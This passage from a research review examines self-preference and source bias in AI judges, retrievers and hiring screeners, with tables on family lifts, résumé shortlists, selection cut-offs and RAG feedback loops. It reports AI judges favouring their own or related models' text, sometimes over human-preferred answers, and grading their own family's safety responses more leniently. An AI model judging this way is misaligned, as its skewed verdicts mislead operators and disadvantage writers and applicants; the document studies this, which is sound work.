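| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

All four lifts are positive, and they no longer track how strong the answers are. The overall lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. A repeat with the smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6. The size of the lift depends on choices in the analysis, and it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variants.

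An effect of this size can change which candidate wins. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family.

### Whether quality or noise could explain the lift

A Gemma judge might favour Gemma's answers because they have real merits that other judges don't detect. To check, the researchers had three people label 400 pairs without knowing which model had written each answer. They excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to the models' verdicts. On those pairs, adding the human verdict to the regression changed the coefficient for a shared family from 0.370 to 0.382.

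This check is weaker than it looks because one related judge and three unrelated ones assessed every answer, whatever its quality. Quality was therefore balanced between related and unrelated judges, and adding a measure of it could hardly have changed the coefficient. A better test would take the pairs on which the related judge disagreed with the others and check which side people agreed with.

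The other rival explanation is noise, but a few points of real family preference can easily remain after a large amount of noise is removed. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty. That figure is a share of all the support judges gave their own answers when those answers were worse, including guesses. The 6.7 points are a difference between judges looking at the same answers, so much of the guessing has already cancelled out.

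Some noise can still affect the result. Even if the four judges agree about quality and favour no family, some may be more decisive than others. An indecisive judge gives every family about 0.5, which makes a weak family look better than it is. This alone could explain the Yi judge's 0.497 for the weakest answers in the test. A decisive judge instead raises the score of a strong family. The Qwen judge, whose relative wrote the strongest answers, was also the least likely to change its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift drops to 3.7 points.

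Gemma's result is harder to explain away, because the other judges scored its answers below 0.5 and its own judge scored them above, and a difference in decisiveness can't move a score across 0.5. The Gemma judge was also indecisive. It named a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the order changed. Random errors around a stable preference would produce at most 50%, so it was mostly following position. Those pairs each count as 0.5, so to average 0.543 the judge must have chosen the Gemma answer in roughly 70% of the pairs where it was consistent. This assumes it was no more consistent on pairs with a Gemma answer than on others.

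The experiment is therefore good evidence that family preference exists, but less certain evidence of how strong it is in each family. The four families are now old, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading closed models.

### Familiar text

Why would a judge favour a relative's text when nothing tells it who wrote what? One answer is that the text is familiar. Perplexity summarises how surprising a language model finds a passage of *n* tokens (words or parts of words):

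perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(tokenₖ | earlier tokens))

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that a model acting as a judge favours its own text because that text has the lowest perplexity for it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in four, on a geometric average. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), their study found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever had written it.

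*Who Judges Matters* extends the idea to model families. Over the first 400 characters of each answer, judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to answers from their own family and −1.38 to the rest. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, where lower means more predictable.

The researchers then added this difference in likelihood to their regression, and the coefficient for a shared family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A shared family had raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before this adjustment, compared with about 12% among equally predictable answers. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

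This result doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because adding a predictor to this kind of regression changes the scale of the other coefficients, even if the new predictor is unrelated to the others. Shared training could also make a relative's text both more predictable to the judge and closer to the kind of answer the judge rates highly, without either causing the other. Testing whether familiarity causes the preference would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

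If models favour their own family's text mainly because it is familiar, they will also favour other AI text. AI-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human text for language models in general, so a judge that rewards predictable text would favour AI text over human text, and text from its own family most of all. A ranker from another family would then remove only part of the problem. Perplexity was also the leading explanation for source bias in search, where researchers first described that bias.

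### Search models that rank AI text higher

Dai and colleagues coined the term "source bias" in 2024, after finding that neural search models ranked AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. These models, called dense retrievers, compare embeddings of the query and each passage, much as X's feed does with people and posts. The ones in these studies are small, and many descend from BERT, a Google model from 2018. Llama 2 had produced the AI passages by rewriting human ones. It belongs to a different model family from the retrievers, so a shared family did not cause the preference.

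Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the finding and examined when in training it appears. The retrievers in the earlier work had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl also tested versions from before that step, which were trained on raw or automatically paired text without human relevance labels.

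The study used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions), in which every human passage has a counterpart written by Llama 2. Each ranked list received one score for how high the relevant human passages ranked and another for the relevant AI passages. The table shows results for a retriever called Contriever, counting only the top result. It gives the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, and positive figures mean that human text ranked higher.

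| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the human passages of the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the Llama 2 versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The same network can favour either source, depending on what it was trained on. Results for the other retrievers were less consistent. Across four retrievers and two collections, seven of the eight results favoured AI text after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. But in three of the eight, the fine-tuning had weakened or reversed an even stronger initial preference for AI text. Wherever a retriever starts, it tends to end up with a moderate preference for AI text. This description fits the figures better than Xion and Nejdl's conclusion that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text.

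They also tested the perplexity explanation directly. To measure how predictable a passage was to the retriever itself, they reattached the part of BERT that predicts missing words. They then counted how often the more predictable of two matching passages also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen far more than half the time. The rates were close to 50% and often below it: 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact, and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The reattached part was trained with the original BERT, so its predictions may be unreliable when the network has changed a lot. Still, the result does not support the idea that retrievers use predictability as a shortcut.

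### How relevance labels teach the preference

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how MS MARCO's labels could reward AI writing. The collection predates modern language models, and nobody labelled it for that purpose.

Huang and colleagues first tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections, measuring how much of the top five places went to human and AI text, with higher places counting for more. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned towards AI text in all 70 pairings of retriever and collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models and for models trained without labels. One general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections. After three of the models trained without labels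 were fine-tuned on MS MARCO, 38 of their 42 results favoured AI text.

During this training, a retriever learns to give high scores to relevant passages and low scores to the rest. Anything that separates the two groups helps, whether or not it has to do with the query. The passages that people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO differed from the others in style as well as content. They had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that has picked up the style of relevant passages will therefore give AI text some credit it hasn't earned:

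score ≈ match in meaning + match in style

The embeddings fit this account. Huang and colleagues averaged the shift in embeddings from irrelevant to relevant passages, and the shift from human-written to AI-written versions. The two average shifts pointed in similar directions and were much more closely aligned than random directions would be.

The best evidence comes from changing the training examples. If the irrelevant examples are passages that people marked as relevant to some other query, style no longer distinguishes them from the relevant ones. Retrievers trained this way had an average preference for AI text of 0.023, compared with 0.097 for the usual mix of examples and 0.109 when all the irrelevant passages were deliberately difficult. A score of 1 would mean that AI text took every top place. The less biased retrievers were also worse at finding relevant passages, and the change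 in examples altered more than their style, so Huang and colleagues describe labels as a plausible contributor, not the sole cause.

Their figures also show that perplexity alone explains little of the retrievers' scores. Lower perplexity went with higher scores, as expected, but across some 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages the correlation was only between −0.02 and −0.03, which accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation. Perplexity seems to be one weak indicator of a broader style that the retrievers have learned.

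Likelihood is still a good candidate explanation for the bias in large language models acting as judges, but for retrievers the evidence favours training labels much more strongly. This affects the choice of remedy, because two retrievers trained on MS MARCO will probably share the bias even if they come from rival companies. Some rankers, such as BCE, don't have it, but a buyer would have to test for that because it can't be inferred from the developer's name.

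### A taste that language models share

Large language models show a similar preference when they choose between items described by people and items described by models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, modelled their experiment on studies of job discrimination in which researchers send out identical applications under different names. For each of 109 products from an online shop, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of facts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new descriptions from the list. Eight models then saw the human and AI descriptions of the same product, in both orders, and had to recommend one to a client.

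Seven of the eight models chose the product with GPT-4's description 83% to 95% of the time, and the eighth, a small Qwen model, did so 53% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, chose GPT-4's descriptions most often, more than GPT-4 itself did. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the range was 52% to 79%.

GPT-4 might write better adverts, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them which description GPT-4 had written. People chose GPT-4's version in 59 of 214 cases (28%). On the same test with scientific abstracts, people preferred GPT-4's version 60% of the time and the models preferred it 52% to 82% of the time, so there the models may have been responding to better writing. The human comparison is the weak point of the study because it rests on a few hundred choices by research assistants, who were not actually buying anything.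 Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

The 2025 PNAS version added film summaries and had five models both write and choose. Żatuchin used its 21,828 valid choices to separate the models' shared taste from any preference for their own text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Models favoured their own text by an extra 1.9 points, with a confidence interval of −0.8 to 4.6, so the effect may be zero. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculation uses public data.

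These data provide almost no evidence about family preference. The only related pair was GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which supported each other's text slightly less than expected.

The own-text effect of two points or less and the family lift of 6.7 points come from studies that used different models and tasks, and also different comparisons. Laurito and colleagues always compared an AI text with a human one. The models' shared preference for AI text was worth 41 to 59 points for GPT-4's product descriptions, and the AI text won so often that a model had little room to favour its own any further. In *Who Judges Matters*, both texts came from AI models, so any general preference for AI writing helped both equally, and a few points of family preference could decide which text won.

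In a feed, too, the shared preference for AI text matters most where AI-written posts compete with human ones, and a ranker from another family would probably favour the AI posts as well. Where most posts are AI-written, a ranker's preference for its own family helps decide which model's users rank highest, so changing the ranker would change which users benefit. There is some sign in AI search that different families have similar selection preferences. Wu and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, inferred the rules that search assistants built on Gemini, GPT and Claude use to select web pages, and found that the three shared 79% to 84% of them.

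### A same-family test that found no favour for AI text

Not every experiment finds a preference for AI text, even when the writer and judge come from the same model family. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded each version's relevance to its query on a four-point scale. It graded the rewritten passages no higher than the originals and, if anything, slightly lower.

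The task may explain the result. The judge had to decide whether a passage answered a question, which leaves less room for style to matter than choosing the better of two texts does. It also graded one passage at a time on a coarse scale, so a small preference would rarely change the grade. That fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that self-preference is weaker in judges that see a single text, but one experiment with one pair of models is weak evidence for choosing rankers on that basis.

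Balog and colleagues did find a different bias, in which a language-model judge favoured language-model rankers. They built an "oracle" ranking by sorting search results by human relevance labels, and compared it with rankings by language models. Scored with human labels on one set of queries, the oracle got 0.892 out of 1 and a Gemini-based ranker got 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle got 0.864 and the ranker got 0.947. This judge scored every language-model ranker above the oracle.

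Part of this reversal was inevitable because the oracle was sorted by the same labels that people then used to score it. It got credit for every mistake in those labels and would lose some of that credit with any other judge. The rest suggests that a ranker and a judge built from similar models make correlated errors, misjudging the same passages in the same way, so their results confirm each other. All the language models in the test came from Google, so the experiment can't show whether another company's judge would have agreed less. It does show that a judge can be neutral about AI-written text and still be a poor check on an AI ranker.

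### Mixed results on safety and image captions

In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to prompts that involve risks to children. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both as judges and as models under test. They plotted the share of responses that each judge failed and saw no strong tendency for judges to go easier on their own family than on others, which seems at first to show no family preference.

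This is the row comparison again, with the same flaw. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in the benchmark, at 58%, so even a lenient GPT-5.4 judge would fail GPT-5.4's responses more often than other models' responses. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. In that regression, the odds that a judge would fail a response were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family. This leniency was too small to change the order of the models in the benchmark.

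The number of verdicts matches three judges scoring five models on 500 prompts, and the only model from each judge's family among those five was the judge itself. By the definitions used here, the result is evidence of self-preference and does not show how a judge treats other models in its family.

Results vary most among judges that look at images as well as text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions as well as their own, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions.

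Models often favoured related models too. Four of the models are built on Qwen language models, and they favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings, more than in almost any other possible group of four from the models Koyama and colleagues tested. One of the four, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI rather than Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so a preference can extend to another developer's model when the two share a base model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses some of its trained components and its training data.

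But some of the strongest mutual preferences were between models with no known relationship. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other. They may have been trained on overlapping data, or one may have been trained on text the other wrote, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for outsiders to check. An operator who replaced a GPT ranker with a DeepSeek one to avoid family preference could end up with a ranker that favours much the same content.

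## From a biased score to who gets seen

Many of the preferences measured so far are only a few points, which may not matter in a score alone. A ranking uses scores to fill a limited number of places, usually far fewer than there are texts. The fewer texts get through, the more a small preference affects which ones do.

### A small bonus at different cut-offs

Suppose a feed draws on equal numbers of posts from two groups. Quality follows the same normal distribution (the bell curve) in both, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ranker measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.2 to the score of every post in the favoured group. It shows every post that scores above a cut-off *t*, set so that a share *k* of all posts gets in:

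½ × [1 − Φ(*t* − 0.2)] + ½ × [1 − Φ(*t*)] = *k*

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The cut-off is 0.1 for showing the top half and 2.44 for showing the top 1%.

| Posts shown | Chance for a favoured post | Chance for any other post | Favoured group's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54% |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Top 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 63% |
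| Top 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 66% |

The share rises because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. At any score *s*, there are exp(0.2*s* − 0.02) favoured posts for each unfavoured one. That ratio is 1 at a score of 0.1, about 1.2 at a score of 1 and about 1.8 at a score of 3.

The bonus changes the outcome for more posts when the cut-off is generous. If the top half of 10,000 posts is shown, the favoured group gains about 200 places, and an unfavoured post's chance of being shown falls by 8%. If only the top 1% is shown, the favoured group gains just 13 places, but an unfavoured post's chance falls by 26%.

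With a bonus of 0.2, a favoured post beats a randomly chosen post from the other group 55.6% of the time, which is 5.6 points above an even chance. The family lift in *Who Judges Matters* is about that size, at 6.7 points, although the comparison is loose because that experiment paired answers to the same prompt. Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about hiring in *Bias in context*. They estimated the effect of biased evaluations across a wide range of scenarios and concluded that small biases have big consequences.

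### What would change the result

The calculation assumes that the groups are the same size, that quality is normally distributed with the same average and spread in each group, that every favoured post gets the same bonus, and that a single ranker makes no other errors.

Equal spread may be the most fragile of these assumptions. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision maker whose estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. The noisier group can then be overrepresented at the top without any bonus. If its scores have a standard deviation 10% larger than the other group's, it gets half the places in the top 50% and 64.5% of those in the top 1%. This could favour human writers, since AI text may well vary less in quality. A favoured group with the 0.2 bonus and a 10% narrower spread would get 54% of the places in the top half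 but only 48% of those in the top 1%.

The effect of a bias also depends on how scores are distributed. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) models committees that mark down one group's work, using power laws, which have far more extreme values than a bell curve. Under a power law, a group marked down by a fixed proportion loses the same share of places at every strict cut-off, and a fixed bonus makes less difference towards the top.

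Random error dilutes the bonus. If the errors vary as much as quality does, the bonus of 0.2 shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations of the final score, and the favoured group's share of the top 1% falls from 63% to 59%. Errors in real screening can be large. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the presentation of 102 invented candidates' résumés without changing the facts. When both résumés in a pair had the same kind of change, small open models changed their verdict in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, though some of those changes only created or broke a tie. With one of the models, AI polish changed fewer verdicts than simulated text-extraction errors did.

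Personalisation dilutes the bonus in the same way, because a post's score also depends on the reader's interests. But those interests vary, while the bonus favours the same posts in every feed, so it doesn't average out across readers.

When ranking has several stages, the effect of a bias depends on which stage adds it. Suppose one stage keeps the best 10% of posts and the next keeps the best 10% of those. If only the first stage adds the bonus and the next measures quality exactly, the favoured group gets half the places, because every post in the true top 1% still passes the first stage. If only the last stage adds the bonus, the favoured group gets the full 63%. Bias in an early stage does more damage when that stage is also noisy, since later stages can't restore posts that have already been removed.

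### The résumé experiment

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests in detail how such a preference affects a shortlist. The researchers used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, which job seekers in 24 occupations had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the summary from each résumé and asked a model to write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest. They did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

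Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person. It saw only the two summaries, in random order and without a job description, and had to pick the stronger résumé. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries.

The study reports the gap between how often a judge picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. Because the judge must pick one of the two, a gap of 82 points means that it picked its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The university's announcement, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls these gaps "self-preference rates", which can wrongly suggest that the model chose its own text 82% of the time. Before any adjustment for quality, the gaps for the eight models ranged from 26 to 98 points.

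Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. The first was a regression that predicted the judge's choice from who had written each summary and from measurable features of the text. These included its length, tone, use of pronouns and verbs, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The coefficient for the judge's own authorship, β, gives the gap that would remain between two summaries with identical features:

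gap = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives a gap of 82 points. The gaps for the larger models ranged from 67 to 82 points. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the smallest Llama had none. These figures come from the latest version of the study. In 2025, Xu and colleagues gave the range as 68–92% in a conference abstract and 68–88% in an earlier full version.

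In the other control, eighteen paid annotators each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries over human-written ones, even where the annotators thought the human-written one was better.

### From a preference to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. In each run they drew five people from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge then picked four of the ten summaries. An unbiased judge would pick two of each on average. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times per occupation and averaged the results of three judges: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3.

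Entries with a summary written by the judge model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. If the percentages are relative increases, as the wording suggests, these entries filled between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places on average. If they are percentage-point gaps in selection rate, as elsewhere in the study, these entries filled up to 3.5 of the four.

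On the ratio reading, the simulation is consistent with a bonus of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. That is surprisingly small for judges that almost always preferred their own text in the paired test, probably because both summaries in a pair described the same person and differed in little but the writing. In the simulation the people differed too, so their qualifications affected the choice as well as the style. The simulation also had a generous cut-off, selecting four in ten people. If only the top 1% were selected, the calculation above implies that a bonus of 0.5 standard deviations would give the favoured group almost 80% of the places.

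The simulation leaves out most of a real application, including the applicant's work history. It also gives the judge two summaries for the same applicant, whereas a real applicant submits only one.

### Against other models' summaries

The preference was much less consistent when both summaries came from models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each judged their own summaries against those of the other two. Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with each model told to polish the human summary without adding or removing anything. The table gives the gap in percentage points in favour of the judge's own text. The adjusted figures are calculated from the study's coefficients using the formula above.

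| Judge | Rival text | New summary, unadjusted | New summary, adjusted | Polish only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | +69 | +16 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 | +23 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | +45 | +5 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 | +33 |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 | +6 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text throughout. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own in both versions of the experiment. Llama 3.3 showed no clear preference among the new summaries but strongly preferred its own polished versions to GPT-4o's. The human ratings showed no statistically significant self-preference for any of the three models, but they were too imprecise to detect a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.3 against GPT-4o ran from −22 to +47 points.

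Some of the apparent self-preference also reflects a preference that the models share. Before adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's by even more, 39 points. Llama's 33-point self-preference in the polishing test shrinks in the same way, because GPT-4o also preferred Llama's version, by 25 points.

### Kinship or polish

The résumé study tests for self-preference, not for a same-family effect. The three models that judged one another came from three developers, and no judge compared a summary by another model in its own family with one by an unrelated model. When the comparison is with human text, the study can't separate self-preference from a general preference for AI text.

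The existing results don't include a test in which a judge chooses between a human summary and one by an unrelated model. If GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's summaries over human ones as often as it picked its own, shared model family would not explain its preference for its own summaries over human ones. The existing results suggest this is the case, since GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to human ones and DeepSeek's to its own.

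The quality control doesn't rule out real differences in quality between the summaries. The models wrote their new summaries from the whole résumé, and some added facts that the applicant had left out of the original summary. In one example from the study, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and network problems, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and work as a teacher and nursing aide. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the one with more evidence. Similarity to the rest of the résumé captures at most part of this difference.

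The polishing test removes most of that advantage. GPT-4o's adjusted gap falls from 82 points to 49 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 78 to 47, but Llama 3.3's falls only from 79 to 69. A substantial preference therefore survives when the facts stay the same, though it could be a preference for good editing. The regression may also understate self-preference, because it adjusts for tone and word choice, which are part of a model's style.

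The human check is weak for a different reason, which is that the annotators and the judges did different tasks. The annotators could open the original résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, whereas the judges saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used only applications written by AI, so they did not compare AI writing with human writing. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the CVs and letters, separately and together, producing 414,000 scores on a ten-point scale.

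When the judges saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models' letters were best. The correlation between two judges' rankings of the letters for one candidate averaged 0.63. Adding the CV lowered that correlation to 0.27 and cut the largest average advantage any writer had from 0.45 points to 0.12.

Self-preference was small by then. The largest was in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave its own letters 0.22 points more than it gave the average letter for the same candidate. But the nine judges together gave those letters 0.10 points more than average, so only about half of the 0.22 was specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. Judges also didn't reliably favor letters by models from the same developer. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked letters by OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini highest, and placed those by DeepSeek-R1-8B about two places below the middle.

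### Who gains and who loses

Who loses visibility depends on the kind of preference. If rankers score AI-polished text higher in general, people who write unaided lose visibility to everyone who uses AI. If each ranker scores its own model's text higher, people who use other tools lose visibility too. If all rankers score the same models' text highest, people who use lower-scoring tools lose visibility whichever model does the ranking.

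Pagan and colleagues measured this last kind of loss. Each judge first ranked the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone. The researchers then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 candidates letters written by another. Adding letters displaced 7.6% to 9.5% of the top 25 even when one model wrote them all. The worst pairing, with letters by Llama 3.1 8B for the stronger candidates and by DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, displaced a further 7.3%, or 1.8 people out of 25, and up to 3.2 people with some judges. A real pool would mix the tools, so these are worst cases.

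Both small models that can run on a laptop ranked low. Pagan and colleagues see this as a disadvantage for poorer applicants because they assume that people without a subscription run such models at home. Many of those people would more likely use a free chatbot.

The size of each person's gain or loss also depends on how many others have the same advantage. With the 0.2 bonus and room for 1% of posts, the chances of being shown are:

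| Share of posts with the bonus | Chance with the bonus | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.57% | 0.94% |
| 50% | 1.26% | 0.74% |
| 90% | 1.04% | 0.60% |

Early users of the favoured model gain a lot, while each other person loses little. Once nearly everyone uses it, users gain almost nothing, but the few who don't use it lose 40% of their chances, so people have to use the model just to keep their place.

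Readers lose much less than writers, at least in quality. In the original example with two equal groups, the average quality of the top 1% falls only from 2.665 to 2.652 standard deviations above the mean, because the bonus mostly replaces one very good post with another that is nearly as good. An operator who watches only reader satisfaction would probably never notice the change, even though unfavoured writers have lost a quarter of their chances. Readers may lose more in variety if the displaced posts differ in content from those that replace them.

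In hiring, an interviewer can catch a weak candidate who got through screening because their letter scored well, but a strong candidate who was screened out never reaches the interview. Pagan and colleagues point out that the rejected candidate has no way of learning that the choice of writing tool decided the outcome. The employer usually doesn't know which tool anyone used.

### What a field measurement would need

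Both hiring studies are laboratory experiments. In the cover-letter study, none of the candidates had applied for the job. Measuring the effect on a live platform would require several things outsiders rarely have.

The first is a record of which model wrote what. Guessing the model from style would be circular, because a ranker may respond to the same style. A platform with its own drafting tool could log when writers use it, but people who choose to draft with AI differ from those who don't. A cleaner design would offer writers drafts from randomly chosen models.

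The ranker needs to vary too. The platform could send a random part of its traffic through a ranker from another family while keeping the pool of posts the same. As in the earlier example of the Qwen and Llama rankers, the swap would separate family preference from source bias, but not source bias from better writing. To separate those two, the platform needs a measure of quality that the ranking hasn't influenced, such as blind ratings or readers' responses to posts shown in random positions. Clicks alone aren't enough, because people click on what they see first.

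The logs would have to cover every post that entered the process, with its score at each stage, because a study of only the posts people saw would miss those an early filter removed. Views are also limited, so when one post gains views, another loses them, and comparing the two directly would count the same shift twice. It is safer to compare whole feeds, or whole job adverts.

An employer could start by having a judge from another family re-score its stored applications and seeing which names on the shortlist change. To find out whether those changes correct mistakes by the first judge, the employer would have to interview a random sample of the people that judge rejected.

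## Feedback loops through search and recommendation

The calculations so far covered a single round of ranking. In a feedback loop, what a system selects in one round changes what it can select in the next, so a small preference can give the favoured texts a growing lead. If the rounds were independent, the lead would be equally small in every round.

Such a loop can run while the writing model's weights stay the same. A search assistant may answer differently next month because the pages it reads have changed. A recommender, which picks items for each user, may choose differently because engineers have retrained it on clicks that its earlier choices helped to produce. Retraining the writing model, or teaching it what a ranker scores highly, would add more loops.

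### How far a small advantage can grow

With the bonus of 0.2, a favoured post beat a post from the other group 55.6% of the time, which is odds of 1.25 to 1. Suppose a ranker favours one group's texts at those odds, and a new pool of texts replaces the old one after each round. A share *f* of the new texts imitates the ones the ranker selected, so it comes from the two groups in the same proportions. The rest comes from outside the loop, half from each group. If the favoured group makes up a share *x* of the pool, then

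share of places = 1.25*x* / (1 + 0.25*x*)

next *x* = *f* × share of places + (1 − *f*) × ½

If all new text imitates selected text, the favoured group's odds grow by a quarter each round. If the group starts with half the pool, it has 75% after five rounds, 90% after ten, and eventually nearly all of it. If some text keeps arriving from outside, the group's share levels off.

| New texts that imitate selected ones | Favoured group's final share of the pool | Its final share of places |
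|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 56% |
| Half | 55% | 61% |
| 90% | 80% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The same small preference can therefore give the favored text a modest lead or let it displace everything else, depending on how much new text enters the system. Most simulations of these loops add little or no new text.

### The search loop

The loop in AI search starts when an assistant answers a question using pages it has retrieved, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone then has the model expand the answer into an article and publishes it. Once a search engine indexes the article, the assistant may retrieve, use and cite it when the next person asks.

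The article preserves only one of the answers the model could have given. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question and the same pages produce varied answers. If a model names a restaurant in half its answers, the article either names it or leaves it out. As later answers rely more on that article, the restaurant's chance of a mention moves toward 100% or zero, depending on whether the article named it.

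In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both work for Graphite, which advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

The researchers used 1,019 questions. Most were requests to compare named things, such as the best Twitch streamers, and the rest were requests for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The researchers left out factual questions because every answer to those should be the same. The starting references for each question were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

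In every round, a model answered the question ten times from its references. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, under instructions not to change the answer. The articles entered the next round in one of three ways:

- **Replace All:** new articles replaced every reference in each of 10 rounds.
- **Replace One:** one new article replaced one original reference per round, for 20 rounds.
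- **Search:** one new article per round joined a pool that still held all the originals, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages. This ran for up to 30 rounds.

Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged each of ten sampled pairs of answers to be paraphrases. The table shows the share of collapsed questions in the first round, before any of the model's own articles entered, and in the last round.

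| Variant | Model | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

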